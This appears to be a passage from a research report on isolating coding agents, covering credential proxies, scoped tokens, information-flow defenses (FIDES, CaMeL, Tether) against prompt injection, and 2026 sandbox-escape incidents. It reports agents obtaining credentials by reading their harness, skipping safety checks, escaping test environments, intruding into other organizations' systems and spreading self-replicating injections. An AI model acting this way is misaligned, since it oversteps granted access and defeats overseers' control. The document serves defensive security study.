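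All 13 of Ghosh's end-to-end checks passed on a real machine. In one, a test server received the real key while the microVM had only the placeholder. In another, the proxy blocked the same placeholder when it appeared in the wrong header. Ghosh also repeatedly fed the software malformed input and found nine flaws, six of them in the proxy. The most serious could have sent a real key to a different site while the log recorded only the approved one. Another could have exposed the key to the agent if a server sent it back.

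Ghosh fixed all nine, but they show that a credential proxy is itself a target for attackers. Tracekit Box is a first release, and Ghosh has not measured its speed or tested it against a capable agent trying to extract a key.

The system also keeps a signed record. A separate program, which the agent cannot reach, must approve each command the host starts, each connection and each changed file. The record names the secret the proxy used and the host that received it, but never contains the secret's value. The agent's changes come out as a patch, a list of edits the host applies after checking every file. Edits to files that control automatic builds need explicit consent.

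In Ghosh's example workflow for GitHub, the job that has permission to write to the repository does not run any of the repository's code. The developer could divide the work in the same way, with the agent fixing the test and a separate step opening the pull request, so that the agent never uses the login. This suits tasks in which only the last step needs a login, but not those in which the agent has to consult private services as it works.

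Ghosh describes the design's main limit as "who, not what". The proxy controls which hosts the agent can reach but does not evaluate what the agent sends them.

### Theft and misuse in four configurations

The numbers in this example are invented. The developer's home directory contains three secrets: a token for the code host, a key for the company's cloud and a database password. The token allows changes to 40 repositories, each holding one project's code and history. The failing test concerns one of these repositories, and that project's folder contains no secrets. Mounting a directory makes it available inside the sandbox.

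| Configuration | Secrets the agent can read | Repositories the agent can change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Container with the home directory mounted | 3 | 40 |
| 2. MicroVM with the home directory mounted | 3 | 40 |
| 3. MicroVM with only the project folder mounted, and a credential proxy | 0 | 40 |
| 4. The same microVM and proxy, with a token for one repository | 0 | 1 |

Replacing the container with a microVM changes neither number. A microVM makes the host's kernel harder to attack, but an attacker can get secrets that are already inside the sandbox without attacking that kernel.

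Configuration 3 leaves out the home directory and adds a proxy. Leaving out the home directory hides all three secrets. On its own, this would also stop the agent from logging in, so it could not change any repository or open the pull request. The proxy adds the token to the agent's requests, which restores access to all 40 repositories. An injected instruction can no longer make the agent send the token to an outsider, but it can still make the agent alter one of the 39 unrelated projects, because the proxy will add the token to that request too.

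The table leaves out some benefits of stopping theft. A thief who has the token can use it from any computer until someone revokes it. With the proxy, any misuse has to go through the agent. The proxy can log that misuse, which ends when the developer closes the session. The agent also can no longer use the cloud key or the database password, neither of which the task required.

In configuration 4, the code host itself rejects changes to the other 39 repositories. A decrypting proxy could enforce the same limit by checking which repository each request targets, but that would depend on the proxy interpreting every request correctly. A narrower token remains limited even if the proxy fails and the token leaks. Lee's *Sandboxing coding agents* describes a real setup of this kind, in which agents can access only one isolated GitHub repository.

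### Scoped and short-lived tokens

The token in configuration 4 is a scoped token, a credential limited to certain resources and actions, and usually to a short time. Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host's keychain, the operating system's password store, and gives the virtual machine a scoped token with reduced permissions for a single session. Anthropic designed it so that revoking the token leaves the user's own login working. Code in the virtual machine may be able to read the token, so the design depends on a stolen token being of little use.

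A time limit makes a stolen token less useful, but does much less to prevent misuse by the agent itself, because an agent that follows an injected instruction can act within seconds. Software also often renews tokens automatically. In Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs failures in cloud systems, the tokens for the agent's own account last about an hour, and Microsoft says that its software refreshes them automatically. The agent would therefore keep its access after a stolen copy of a token had expired.

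Even without an attacker, an expired token can lead an agent to obtain and store new credentials itself. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), by the Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal, describes an early test of Azure SRE Agent in which the agent's short-lived GitHub token expired. The agent read the source code of its harness, the software that controlled it and was supposed to fetch its credentials, and worked out how to request a new login. It then asked a researcher to complete the login, which the researcher did, and saved the new tokens to disk for later use.

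The agent could do this because it could read the harness's files. Microsoft moved the agent's tools and the code it writes into a microVM, and kept the reasoning, the harness and the credentials outside. Microsoft now follows the rule that the sandbox "can use credentials, but it can't possess them".

Programs in the microVM still request credentials as usual, but they receive a handle, a string that only the proxy can exchange for a credential. Each handle works once, for a single tool call, destination and operation. An agent with a handle for pushing a branch to one repository cannot use it to access another repository or change the first one's settings. In the invented example, a handle would also limit each of the agent's requests to one of the 40 repositories.

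Microsoft's documentation is less clear than this account about whether the tool's process receives the token. One passage describes a separate identity service that issues a short-lived token to that process. In another, the proxy attaches the token, so the tool's code never handles it. Microsoft calls credential theft "structurally impossible" in this design, which is plausible only if the proxy attaches the token, because code in a process can usually read whatever that process holds.

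Secrets can also reach the agent as ordinary data. During one investigation, Azure SRE Agent came across a credential in a customer's repository. It repeated the credential in its report and also stored it in memory, alongside a reminder not to use it. Copies therefore remained where nobody would think to look when replacing the credential. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from a tool's output before the model reads it. The filter can remove only the secrets it recognizes, whereas the proxy in Tracekit Box can look for the exact values.

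### Whose authority the agent uses

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* notes that coding agents usually act under the user's identity, with all its permissions. This requires no setup, but the code host's log may not show whether the agent or the developer took an action, and a developer who wants to cut off the agent may have to replace their own login.

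Giving the agent its own account solves these problems, since an administrator can grant that account fewer permissions and close it separately. Lee's agents have a partial version of this separation. They sign their changes with a key that only agents use, so anyone who reads the project's history can see which changes came from an agent.

Giving an agent its own identity creates a new problem when several people share the agent. A user with few permissions can ask the agent to do something that the agent's account allows but the user's does not. Microsoft recognizes this as a confused deputy problem, like the one with Hardy's compiler. If the users also share the agent's memory, the problem is harder to see, because one user may teach the agent something that later affects its work for an administrator.

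Microsoft sets the agent's limits before the model starts reasoning. The user's role determines which tools, memory and credentials the agent has for each request. The environment may give the agent less authority than the user has, but the agent may never expand its own authority. Users with read-only access can watch the agent but not direct it.

Azure SRE Agent also combines both kinds of identity. It first tries an operation with its own account. If that account lacks permission, the agent shows the user a prompt with the details. If the user approves, the operation runs with their credentials, which the system does not keep afterward. This resembles Tymshare's "switch hats" call, except that a person makes the switch. The weak point is the prompt, because users may develop the same approval fatigue as they do with Claude Code's prompts.

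Anthropic also expects agents to eventually use a blend of their own identity and the user's, and it calls for common standards. It refers companies to a project on agent identity and authorization at NIST, the US standards agency.

Another of Microsoft's accidents would have happened even with a secret token and the right identity. Azure SRE Agent had instructions to run five safety checks before deallocating a virtual machine, which means stopping it and releasing its hardware. Once, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent had a similar case in its memory in which deallocation had been safe, and it went ahead. It used its own valid permissions on a machine it was allowed to manage, so preventing the mistake would have required a rule about when it could use those permissions.

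## Limiting what an agent can do with its access, 2025 to 2026

Azure SRE Agent used its own valid permissions when it stopped a virtual machine without finishing its safety checks. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system but does not establish which actions the agent may take there. A scoped token rules out some actions altogether, but it cannot distinguish a pull request the developer wanted from one caused by a stranger's bug report.

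Microsoft advises designers to assume that a model's mistake or an injected instruction can make an agent do anything a user's prompt can. Since at least 2024, researchers have tried to limit those actions based on what the agent has already read.

### Three abilities that are dangerous together

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, June 2025) named three abilities that together let an attacker steal a user's data: access to private data, exposure to text or images that the attacker controls, and a way to send data out. The attack on Claude Cowork needed all three: access to the user's folder, a document with hidden instructions, and uploads to Anthropic's service.

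Meta proposed a similar rule that October in *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it accesses sensitive systems or private data, or it changes state or communicates externally. If it needs all three, a person should supervise it, for example by approving its actions (Blockchain.News, *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*). Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing state, so the rule covers sabotage, such as deleting a shared branch, as well as data theft.

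The agent with the failing test needs all three. The developer could keep it away from bug reports and outside documentation, or give it neither private code nor a login. The most practical choice is probably for the agent to prepare the change and the developer to open the pull request. But the developer then has to check the change, which is a form of the supervision Meta asks for.

A diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels any combination of two of the properties "Safe", which overstates the protection. An agent that reads strangers' text and can edit a public project may do harm without seeing any private data. The rule itself is worded more carefully, and its stated aim is only to avoid the most serious consequences of an injection.

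Both rules apply to a whole session, while CaMeL and FIDES, two designs from 2025, check individual actions. They build on the "Dual LLM" pattern, which Willison described in 2023. In that pattern, one model plans and can use tools but does not read untrusted text, and a second, "quarantined" model reads that text but has no tools.

### CaMeL: writing the plan first

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), the planning model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes a Python program that carries out the whole task. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a security policy before each tool call.

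Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. The program fetches the emails, has the quarantined model summarize them, and sends the summary. If one email contains an instruction to forward the mailbox to an outsider, the quarantined model may try to obey it, but it can only write a bad summary. The program has no step that forwards the mailbox, and nothing in an email can add one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls this property control-flow integrity.

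An attacker can still manipulate the values the program handles. If the program takes the manager's address from an email, a forged email could redirect the summary. The interpreter records that the address came from an email, so it can apply the policy and refuse to send anything there. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* also shows that control-flow integrity can fail when several agents work together, even if each agent has it on its own.

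CaMeL's main limitation is that the planner must write the program before it sees any results. The planner can include conditions, such as sending a reply only if the quarantined model finds a question, but it has to anticipate them. A developer's agent often cannot plan ahead like this, because it has to read the error message before it knows which file to open next.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that 17.5% of newly generated attacks succeeded against an undefended agent and 2.5% against CaMeL, the lowest rate of any defense tested. But CaMeL completed only 27.5% of the tasks. With a filter that screened text before the agent read it, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of the tasks. The rates are all multiples of 2.5%, so there may have been only 40 cases, in which case one attack got past CaMeL and three got past the filter. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL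 significantly slower than lightweight filters, since CaMeL's programs are usually longer than ordinary tool requests.

### FIDES: labels on data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a design from Microsoft that plans one step at a time. FIDES uses information-flow control, a technique dating from the 1970s in which a system labels data, carries the labels along when it copies or combines the data, and refuses any flow that breaks a rule.

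In FIDES, each piece of data has two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and data that combines trusted and untrusted sources counts as untrusted. The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. Anything made from two sources with reader sets R₁ and R₂ may go only to people in both sets, R₁ ∩ R₂.

FIDES checks these labels before each tool call, mainly against two policies:

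- A consequential action, such as a bank transfer, may go ahead only if the decision to take it and its details come from trusted data.
- Data may go out only if everyone who will receive it is among its permitted readers.

The second policy does not stop an injected instruction from influencing the agent. It does limit who can receive the data as a result.

Labels are hard to apply to a language model because any part of its output may depend on anything it has read, and FIDES has to treat all output as if it does. A single untrusted email would therefore make the whole conversation untrusted and block every later consequential action. To avoid this, FIDES stores untrusted results in variables and shows the planner only their names. The planner can pass a variable to a tool unread or query a quarantined model about it. It can also open the variable, but its later actions are then restricted.

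The planner can require the quarantined model to answer only yes or no, or to pick from a fixed list. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, which leaves an attacker almost no room for an instruction, so a policy may let the planner act on it. Repeated questions weaken this protection, because n yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts FIDES to agents that operate a computer through its screen, therefore limits how often the planner can reuse a hidden variable. Its limit of five would allow 32 combinations of answers.

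Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attackers' goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. Against FIDES without its policy checks, 21 succeeded, because nothing prevented the planner from opening untrusted variables and continuing. With the checks on, none succeeded. These counts exclude cases that the benchmark had misjudged. The result depends partly on the setup, because the researchers had marked as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks used, and nobody has such a list for a real mailbox or code repository.

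The checks also blocked a lot of honest work. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with labels and checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

On a simple average of the four environments, task completion fell from 84% without checks to 50% with FIDES. It would have been 42% with labels and checks but no hidden variables. With OpenAI's o1, a better model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Some failures were intended, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is designed to prevent.

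In May 2026 Microsoft released FIDES as part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026).

### The failing test under FIDES

Suppose the developer has two colleagues, and all three may read the project's code. The developer's request is trusted. The bug report comes from a stranger, so FIDES puts it in a variable. The planner asks a quarantined model which of the project's functions the report is about and requires the answer to be one name from a list. The planner then reads that function, fixes it and opens the pull request. A malicious report could at worst send the planner to the wrong function.

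A name may not be enough to find the error. If the planner opens the report itself, the conversation becomes untrusted, and FIDES blocks the pull request unless the developer approves it.

FIDES can also stop a leak that earlier defenses could not. Suppose the agent has read the cloud key, which only the developer may see. The permitted readers of anything it writes afterward are {developer, two colleagues} ∩ {developer}, which is only the developer. FIDES blocks the pull request because it would go to all three people, even though the code host is an approved address and the project is correct. Unlike Lampson's masking, FIDES does not require anyone to know the contents in advance, because it restricts data according to its source.

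The agent also has to run the test, which is a problem for FIDES because it labels a tool's result according to everything the tool may have read. This is easy to work out for a tool that fetches emails, but a shell command may read any file within its reach, including the cloud key and a saved copy of the bug report. A cautious label would therefore mark the result of the first test run as untrusted and readable only by the developer, and the agent could not open a pull request after that. Any looser label would require guessing what the test had read.

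### Fewer approvals, or fewer finished tasks

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the usual comparison with ordinary agents makes designs like FIDES look worse than they are. That comparison counts a task as failed if the policy blocks a necessary step, but lets the ordinary agent take any action without asking. Real coding agents ask for approval before many consequential actions, so the researchers, who include several of FIDES's designers, counted how many approvals each design needed.

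On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals across all the tasks it completed. Adding labels reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES reduced it to 18.8, with similar completion rates. Without any approvals, the ordinary agent completed 24.3% of the tasks and FIDES completed 50.1%.

The group's own design, Prudentia, completed 59.1% of tasks without approvals. It is built on FIDES but gives the planner the policies, so the planner can avoid opening variables unnecessarily. With a newer model, o4-mini, and approvals allowed, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks with 19.2 approvals, while FIDES completed 75.7% with 36.8.

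Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for untrusted text. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. This reduces approval fatigue but makes each decision more important, because a user who overlooks an instruction hidden in the email has authorized whatever follows from it. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user would notice and stop an attack, but testers in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands refused fewer than one in five, which suggests that many users would fail to do so.

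On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use web browsers, attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and website. None succeeded against Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent. But the user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, and the planner could do either without reading what strangers had written. Handling a bug report is harder because the report's content determines what the agent should do.

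Letting an agent continue after the policy blocks an action can also recover some of the lost work. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) points out that under ordinary labeling, an agent that has read untrusted data never regains the permissions it lost. When an action is blocked, APPA lists permitted ways to proceed, such as getting approval for that one call. It can also start a temporary copy of the conversation to read the untrusted text. The copy takes on the restrictions and returns an answer in a fixed form, while the original conversation keeps its permissions. An attacker who controls the copy can still make it return a false answer in the fixed form.

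In APPA's tests, agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 guarded episodes. Even if those episodes were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be about 0.2%. Kravchenko works at Archestra, which has an interest in the design.

How finely a system applies its labels also affects its usefulness. *AgentKernel* (2026) concludes that using one label for an agent's memory of a whole session is safe but unusable, since a single excerpt from the web makes nearly everything in the session off limits. Labeling each memory separately lets the agent do more, but it requires working out which sources each memory came from, and an attacker can write text that makes this harder.

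### Following data through shell commands

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem FIDES had with running the test. The system, from Google DeepMind, runs a command and observes what the command reads instead of trying to predict it.

Tether starts each command in a temporary layer over the file system, so any changes go to a scratch area. It records the command's system calls, and a proxy holds every outgoing network request. Tether uses these records to work out which files the command read, copied, changed or tried to upload, and checks those actions against a policy. If the policy allows them all, Tether keeps the changes and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

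Tether keeps labels between commands, so it can allow a command once and block the same command later. In one example, an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and then repeats the upload. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second because the file now has the inventory's label. A seccomp filter could not make this distinction because it keeps no record of where data came from.

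System calls do not show what a program does with data in its own memory, so if a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data passed between them. The failing test's result gets the labels of only the files the test opened, not those of every file it could have opened. If the test never opens the cloud key file, the agent can still open its pull request.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of coding and system administration. Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs and 4.7% of the 1,590 harmless ones. They also tried Claude Code's auto mode with Claude Sonnet 5 on the same runs.

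| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

The comparison favors Tether because it includes only runs in which Tether could follow every action. Among the excluded runs, 28.2% on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other could be judged only by the meaning of what the agent wrote. For example, an agent can insert malicious code into a file it is allowed to edit without breaking any rule about where data may go. A classifier might notice the malicious code, though not reliably, but Tether would let it through. The developer is exposed to the same attack if the bug report persuades the agent to add a flaw to the project it was meant to edit.

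Most of Tether's false alarms were arguably reasonable. Of the 74, 50 came from edits to protected files the task had not mentioned, and seven from contacting hosts it had not named. The other 17 involved secret files. An agent that searches the whole disk for a word opens every file on it, including secret ones, and Tether then treats the agent as having read them all.

Even a low rate of false alarms matters when attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 were an attack (an invented figure), Tether would block that run and about 47 harmless ones. A developer who reviewed all 48 would have good reason to expect the next blocked run to be harmless.

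### Who writes the labels and policies

Somebody has to decide which data is secret, which sources are trustworthy and what each tool may do. The policy for Tether's tests has 24 rules and many lists of exceptions. Sistla and colleagues also adjusted the labels and permitted hosts for each task based on its description. They compare this to SELinux, a system of access rules for Linux whose practical policies took about five years to develop.

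A language model proposed rules for the policy, the researchers tried them on runs from the benchmarks, and the model revised them until they no longer blocked too much harmless work. This tuning makes the 4.7% look better than it would on a new project, where nobody has tuned the rules.

Tether can also check a policy by mathematical proof. A developer states something that must never happen, such as secret data reaching an outside server, and a language model tries to prove that no sequence of permitted actions leads to it. The proof assistant Lean checks the proof. The researchers proved seven such properties of their policy this way. The proofs depend on Tether correctly working out what each command did and on the developer labeling the right files.

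Labels can also be wrong when they are first attached. *PACE* (2026) notes that CaMeL relies on a trusted request, and that FIDES relies on trusted code around each tool to attach the labels. It addresses systems where attackers can write some of the descriptions that the planner reads. Kolluri and colleagues exclude both malicious tool descriptions and ordinary model mistakes from their threat model. A developer who installs a stranger's MCP server cannot safely assume that its tool descriptions are harmless.

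APPA lets an operator start without labeling every tool. It marks data from an unlabeled tool as unknown and determines the label only when a decision depends on it. If it can't determine the label, it blocks the action. This spreads the labeling out over time, though the operator still has to label any tool that matters.

GitHub uses a simpler source of labels in its Agentic Workflows, which run agents on repositories. According to GitHub's documentation, a gateway assigns trust levels to issues, comments and pull requests based on the author's relationship to the project and whether the content has been merged into the main branch. The gateway removes anything below the chosen level before passing the rest to the model. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a setting that excludes anonymous first-time accounts but admits regular contributors.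 Maintainers choose only one level and don't have to write rules about individual files.

### An addition to isolation

These systems are mostly designed to run alongside a sandbox. Tether cannot work without one, because it relies on the host's kernel and the temporary file system to contain a command until the policy has approved it, and its threat model excludes escapes. Kravchenko and colleagues describe APPA as operating at a different level from sandboxes, because it controls information in the model's conversation and cannot undo what a program has already done outside it. FIDES and Prudentia treat tools as trusted, so something else has to contain a hostile tool.

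*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a separate analysis of how companies could use CaMeL, also calls it a complement to sandboxing. A sandbox that permits email can't distinguish an email containing a legitimate report from one containing stolen data. CaMeL can check where the email's contents and recipient address came from, but it doesn't protect against kernel bugs.

GitHub's product combines the two. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) says the company first put the agent in its own container with a firewall, and sent its tool requests through a gateway in a separate container. GitHub then added the filter on what the agent reads and a limit on what it can change. GitHub's *Example* explains that the project's maintainers list in advance the kinds of change the agent may make, such as opening a pull request, and that GitHub blocks the rest.

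The filter keeps all bug reports from new accounts, hostile or useful, from reaching the agent. Maintainers who want an agent to fix bugs reported by strangers have to lower the trust level. They then depend on the container, the limit on changes, and whoever reviews the pull request.

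## How strong the boundary must be if the agent may attack it, from summer 2026

Tether, FIDES and similar designs rely on a sandbox to contain any program that turns hostile. In May 2026 there seemed little reason to doubt that a sandbox could do this. Anthropic reported that the standard isolation tools under its products had held, and that the failures were in parts it had built itself, such as Claude Cowork's proxy. It advised other companies to rely on mature tools too.

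None of the incidents behind this advice involved an attack on a kernel or a virtual machine, so they are weak evidence of how well either would resist an agent that tried one. Anthropic also said that Claude models had sometimes escaped a sandbox to finish a task, but gave no details. It noted that a more capable model makes fewer obvious errors but is better at finding ways around a restriction.

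### The disclosures of July 2026

In July OpenAI disclosed that models had left their test environment through a service they were allowed to use and had entered systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems.

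Both companies were measuring how well their models could attack computer systems, and both had turned off some of the safeguards that protect their products. OpenAI's models got past a barrier by using a previously unknown flaw, whereas Anthropic's models faced no barrier because Anthropic and the firm that supplied the test environment had misunderstood each other about internet access.

### Were these ordinary design errors?

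In one reading of OpenAI's case, the isolation tools mattered less than how the company had arranged them. OpenAI had separated its agents from one another but let them all use the same networked service. gVisor's developers had already warned about vulnerable services within an attacker's reach, and Lampson's 1973 rule would have required OpenAI either to trust the shared service or to confine it too. OpenAI had in effect trusted the service, which was not secure enough to justify that trust.

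OpenAI's repairs support this reading. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced accounts' permanent access. It redesigned its network controls so that taking over one job or supporting service would not alone give an attacker internet access. It also required stronger sandboxes for code that models write, so it did not treat the arrangement as the only problem.

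People also made mistakes. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Matthew Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, writes that an OpenAI team noticed unexpected messages from an agent on the shared service in late May and did nothing. The company acted in early July, after the service crashed, but left a publicly known flaw unpatched. Green presents the post mainly as refereeing other people's arguments.

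Anthropic at first described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added that the models may have explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. A design error explains how a model reached the internet, but it doesn't explain why the model kept going.

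Careful design could have kept a single flaw from defeating the whole boundary, even though it could not have removed a flaw that nobody knew about. OpenAI's technical report on the incident therefore calls for independent security controls. Suppose two barriers each fail in one run out of 100 (an invented figure). If they fail independently, both fail in one run out of 10,000. If both depend on the same service, one flaw there can defeat them together, and the rate stays at one in 100. Over 141,006 test runs, the number Anthropic searched for incidents like OpenAI's, the dependent barriers would both fail about 1,410 times and the independent ones about 14 times, so even independent barriers need monitoring when agents run this often.

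### Virtual machines against a skilled attacker

Another reading is that the tools themselves are no longer strong enough. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), published in September by the security writer Bruce Schneier, quotes a researcher who tested whether GPT 5.6-Cyber could break out of a virtual machine. In the researcher's view, an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain an agent that is good at hacking, because the virtual machine has too much code to attack, and even giving it a display adds more.

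Readers of the post added that some of the flaws were in QEMU, the large general-purpose program that Firecracker replaced. Paolo Bonzini, a QEMU maintainer, said that one flaw the agent found was in a feature needed only for Windows XP and Windows Server 2003, and that the project should retire it. Firecracker did better in the same researcher's tests. The agent froze the machine by exploiting flaws in the Linux kernel, which developers have since fixed, but it did not escape. The researcher thought it might have escaped with more time.

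These results come from one researcher and one model, and a failed attempt does not prove that a boundary is safe. Still, they fit Firecracker's deliberately small design and weaken Anthropic's argument for mature tools. Years of use show that a tool has resisted human attackers, who had limited time to read obscure code. An agent can search that code with little effort, and old software has a lot of it.

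Containers look even weaker. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* argues that they do not contain capable agents, because agents are already good at combining flaws and the shared kernel supplies some of them. It adds that user namespaces, a common remedy, may increase the risk. They let an ordinary process act as an administrator inside its own sandbox, which can expose kernel code the process could not otherwise reach.

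Some of Schneier's readers disagreed with the pessimism. One, called lurker, wrote that people can contain such agents during experiments and that the experimenters had chosen the wrong tools. Another, MW, doubted that the agent would have had much success without access to outside security research. MW's objection does not help a developer whose agent has to read documentation online.

OpenAI has since tested its own boundaries in the same way. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published in October, reports that its attacking agents found escapes from hardened virtual machines, among other things. So the problem is not limited to virtual machines with default settings.

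Firecracker's makers assumed from the start that the code inside its microVMs would be hostile. People who deploy an agent they trust often drop that assumption and accept a weaker boundary. For example, Claude Code's built-in sandbox on Linux shares the host's kernel and is off by default. Anthropic, by contrast, designed Cowork's virtual machine for the possibility that Claude would someday misbehave. Two of its six main isolation mechanisms sit outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would still work if the agent gained full control inside the virtual machine.

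### Agents that pass instructions to one another

Green's question of whether sandboxing is enough becomes harder when there are many agents. Green cites evidence from OpenAI that models will pass on self-replicating prompt injections, which are instructions that get an agent to repeat them where other agents will read them. Nobody had seen one in the wild when Green wrote at the end of September.

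A sandbox around each agent does little about this, because the agents are there to read and write text. If the agent with the failing test copied a stranger's instruction into its pull request, a colleague's agent might read it during review, even if both agents stayed inside their sandboxes and used only approved addresses.

Anthropic had described two related risks in May. One arises when a main agent has a second agent read untrusted material for it, as in the Dual LLM pattern. If the main agent trusts the second agent's report more than it would trust the material itself, it also gives more trust to any injected instruction that the report repeats. The other is that an agent's memory can carry an injected instruction from one session to the next, even if each session starts in a fresh sandbox.

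Isolation can still reduce the number of routes between agents. OpenAI reduced them by removing shared services, although its attacking agents later found ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. This supports Lampson's doubt that anyone could list every channel. Labels like those in FIDES could help with messages that agents are meant to exchange, where a sandbox cannot.

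### OpenAI's changes to containment

Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that by October OpenAI had decided to train its frontier models, the most capable ones it develops, without internet access. OpenAI set out the wider plan on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

OpenAI now places three barriers around this work, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). A sandbox limits what the model may do, a virtual machine separates the job from the computer it runs on, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to get through these barriers. OpenAI also monitors everything its frontier models produce during research. If the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, it alerts the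 security staff and stops the job.

Stopping a job quickly had already proved difficult. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes an incident on September 20 in which a model in training gained limited internet access. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic stop failed and the job ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

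OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop any research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system stops output where the model runs, so it doesn't rely on each researcher having written a stop function. Output also stops if Control Room fails. 日本時事新聞 attributes the delay of up to 35 seconds to stored copies of the permission to run, and says OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

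The 35 seconds start when a person or an automatic rule triggers the stop. With the same detection times as in September, the model would still have had up to about 19 minutes. That would be a great improvement against an attack that takes hours, but it would not help a developer whose agent sends a private key to a stranger in one request.

OpenAI relies on different protections as a model moves from research to customers. In this table, alignment means training a model to behave as its developer intends.

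| Stage | Where people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments for training and tests | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Employees' real work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Release | Customers' own work | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

The agent with the failing test belongs in the last row, but its access resembles that of an agent in the second row, where OpenAI lets a model reach the internet, the company's Slack and its source code. OpenAI's plan relies less on isolation just as the model gains access to valuable things.

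### From test environments to a user's agent

Some of the summer's findings apply more than others to an agent on a developer's laptop, depending on whether they concern what a model can do or is likely to do.

Findings about a model's ability carry over fairly well to the released model, because safeguards added before release do not remove its skill at finding flaws. A stranger whose instructions got past the safeguards might be able to use that skill. A developer who wants protection against this should consider a small, regularly updated microVM, even if the agent seems trustworthy.

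Findings about how likely an attack is carry over less well to ordinary use. The companies had told the models to attack something, and models in development may not have finished their safety training. OpenAI's research also involves much larger groups of agents than most users would run, and many actions that no person checks. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what its test models did. OpenAI makes the weaker claim that its production safeguards would have flagged the July activity as unsafe. Both companies have an interest in making these claims, but the conditions did differ from ordinary use.

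An experiment at Anthropic suggests that training also affects whether a model will attack its sandbox. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while several publicly available Claude models behaved less badly. However, another language model made up the results of every action, so the experiment measured willingness to attack more than ability. Anthropic was also evaluating its own products.

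OpenAI replayed sessions in which a model had misbehaved during ordinary internal use, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one of these, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared and, without good reason, began logging in to other machines under its owner's control. It also tried to log in to other employees' machines, but failed. Nobody had told the model to attack anything, and a stronger virtual machine would not by itself have kept it off the owner's other machines, because the model already had the access it needed.

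## What published threat models for agents ask for, 2026

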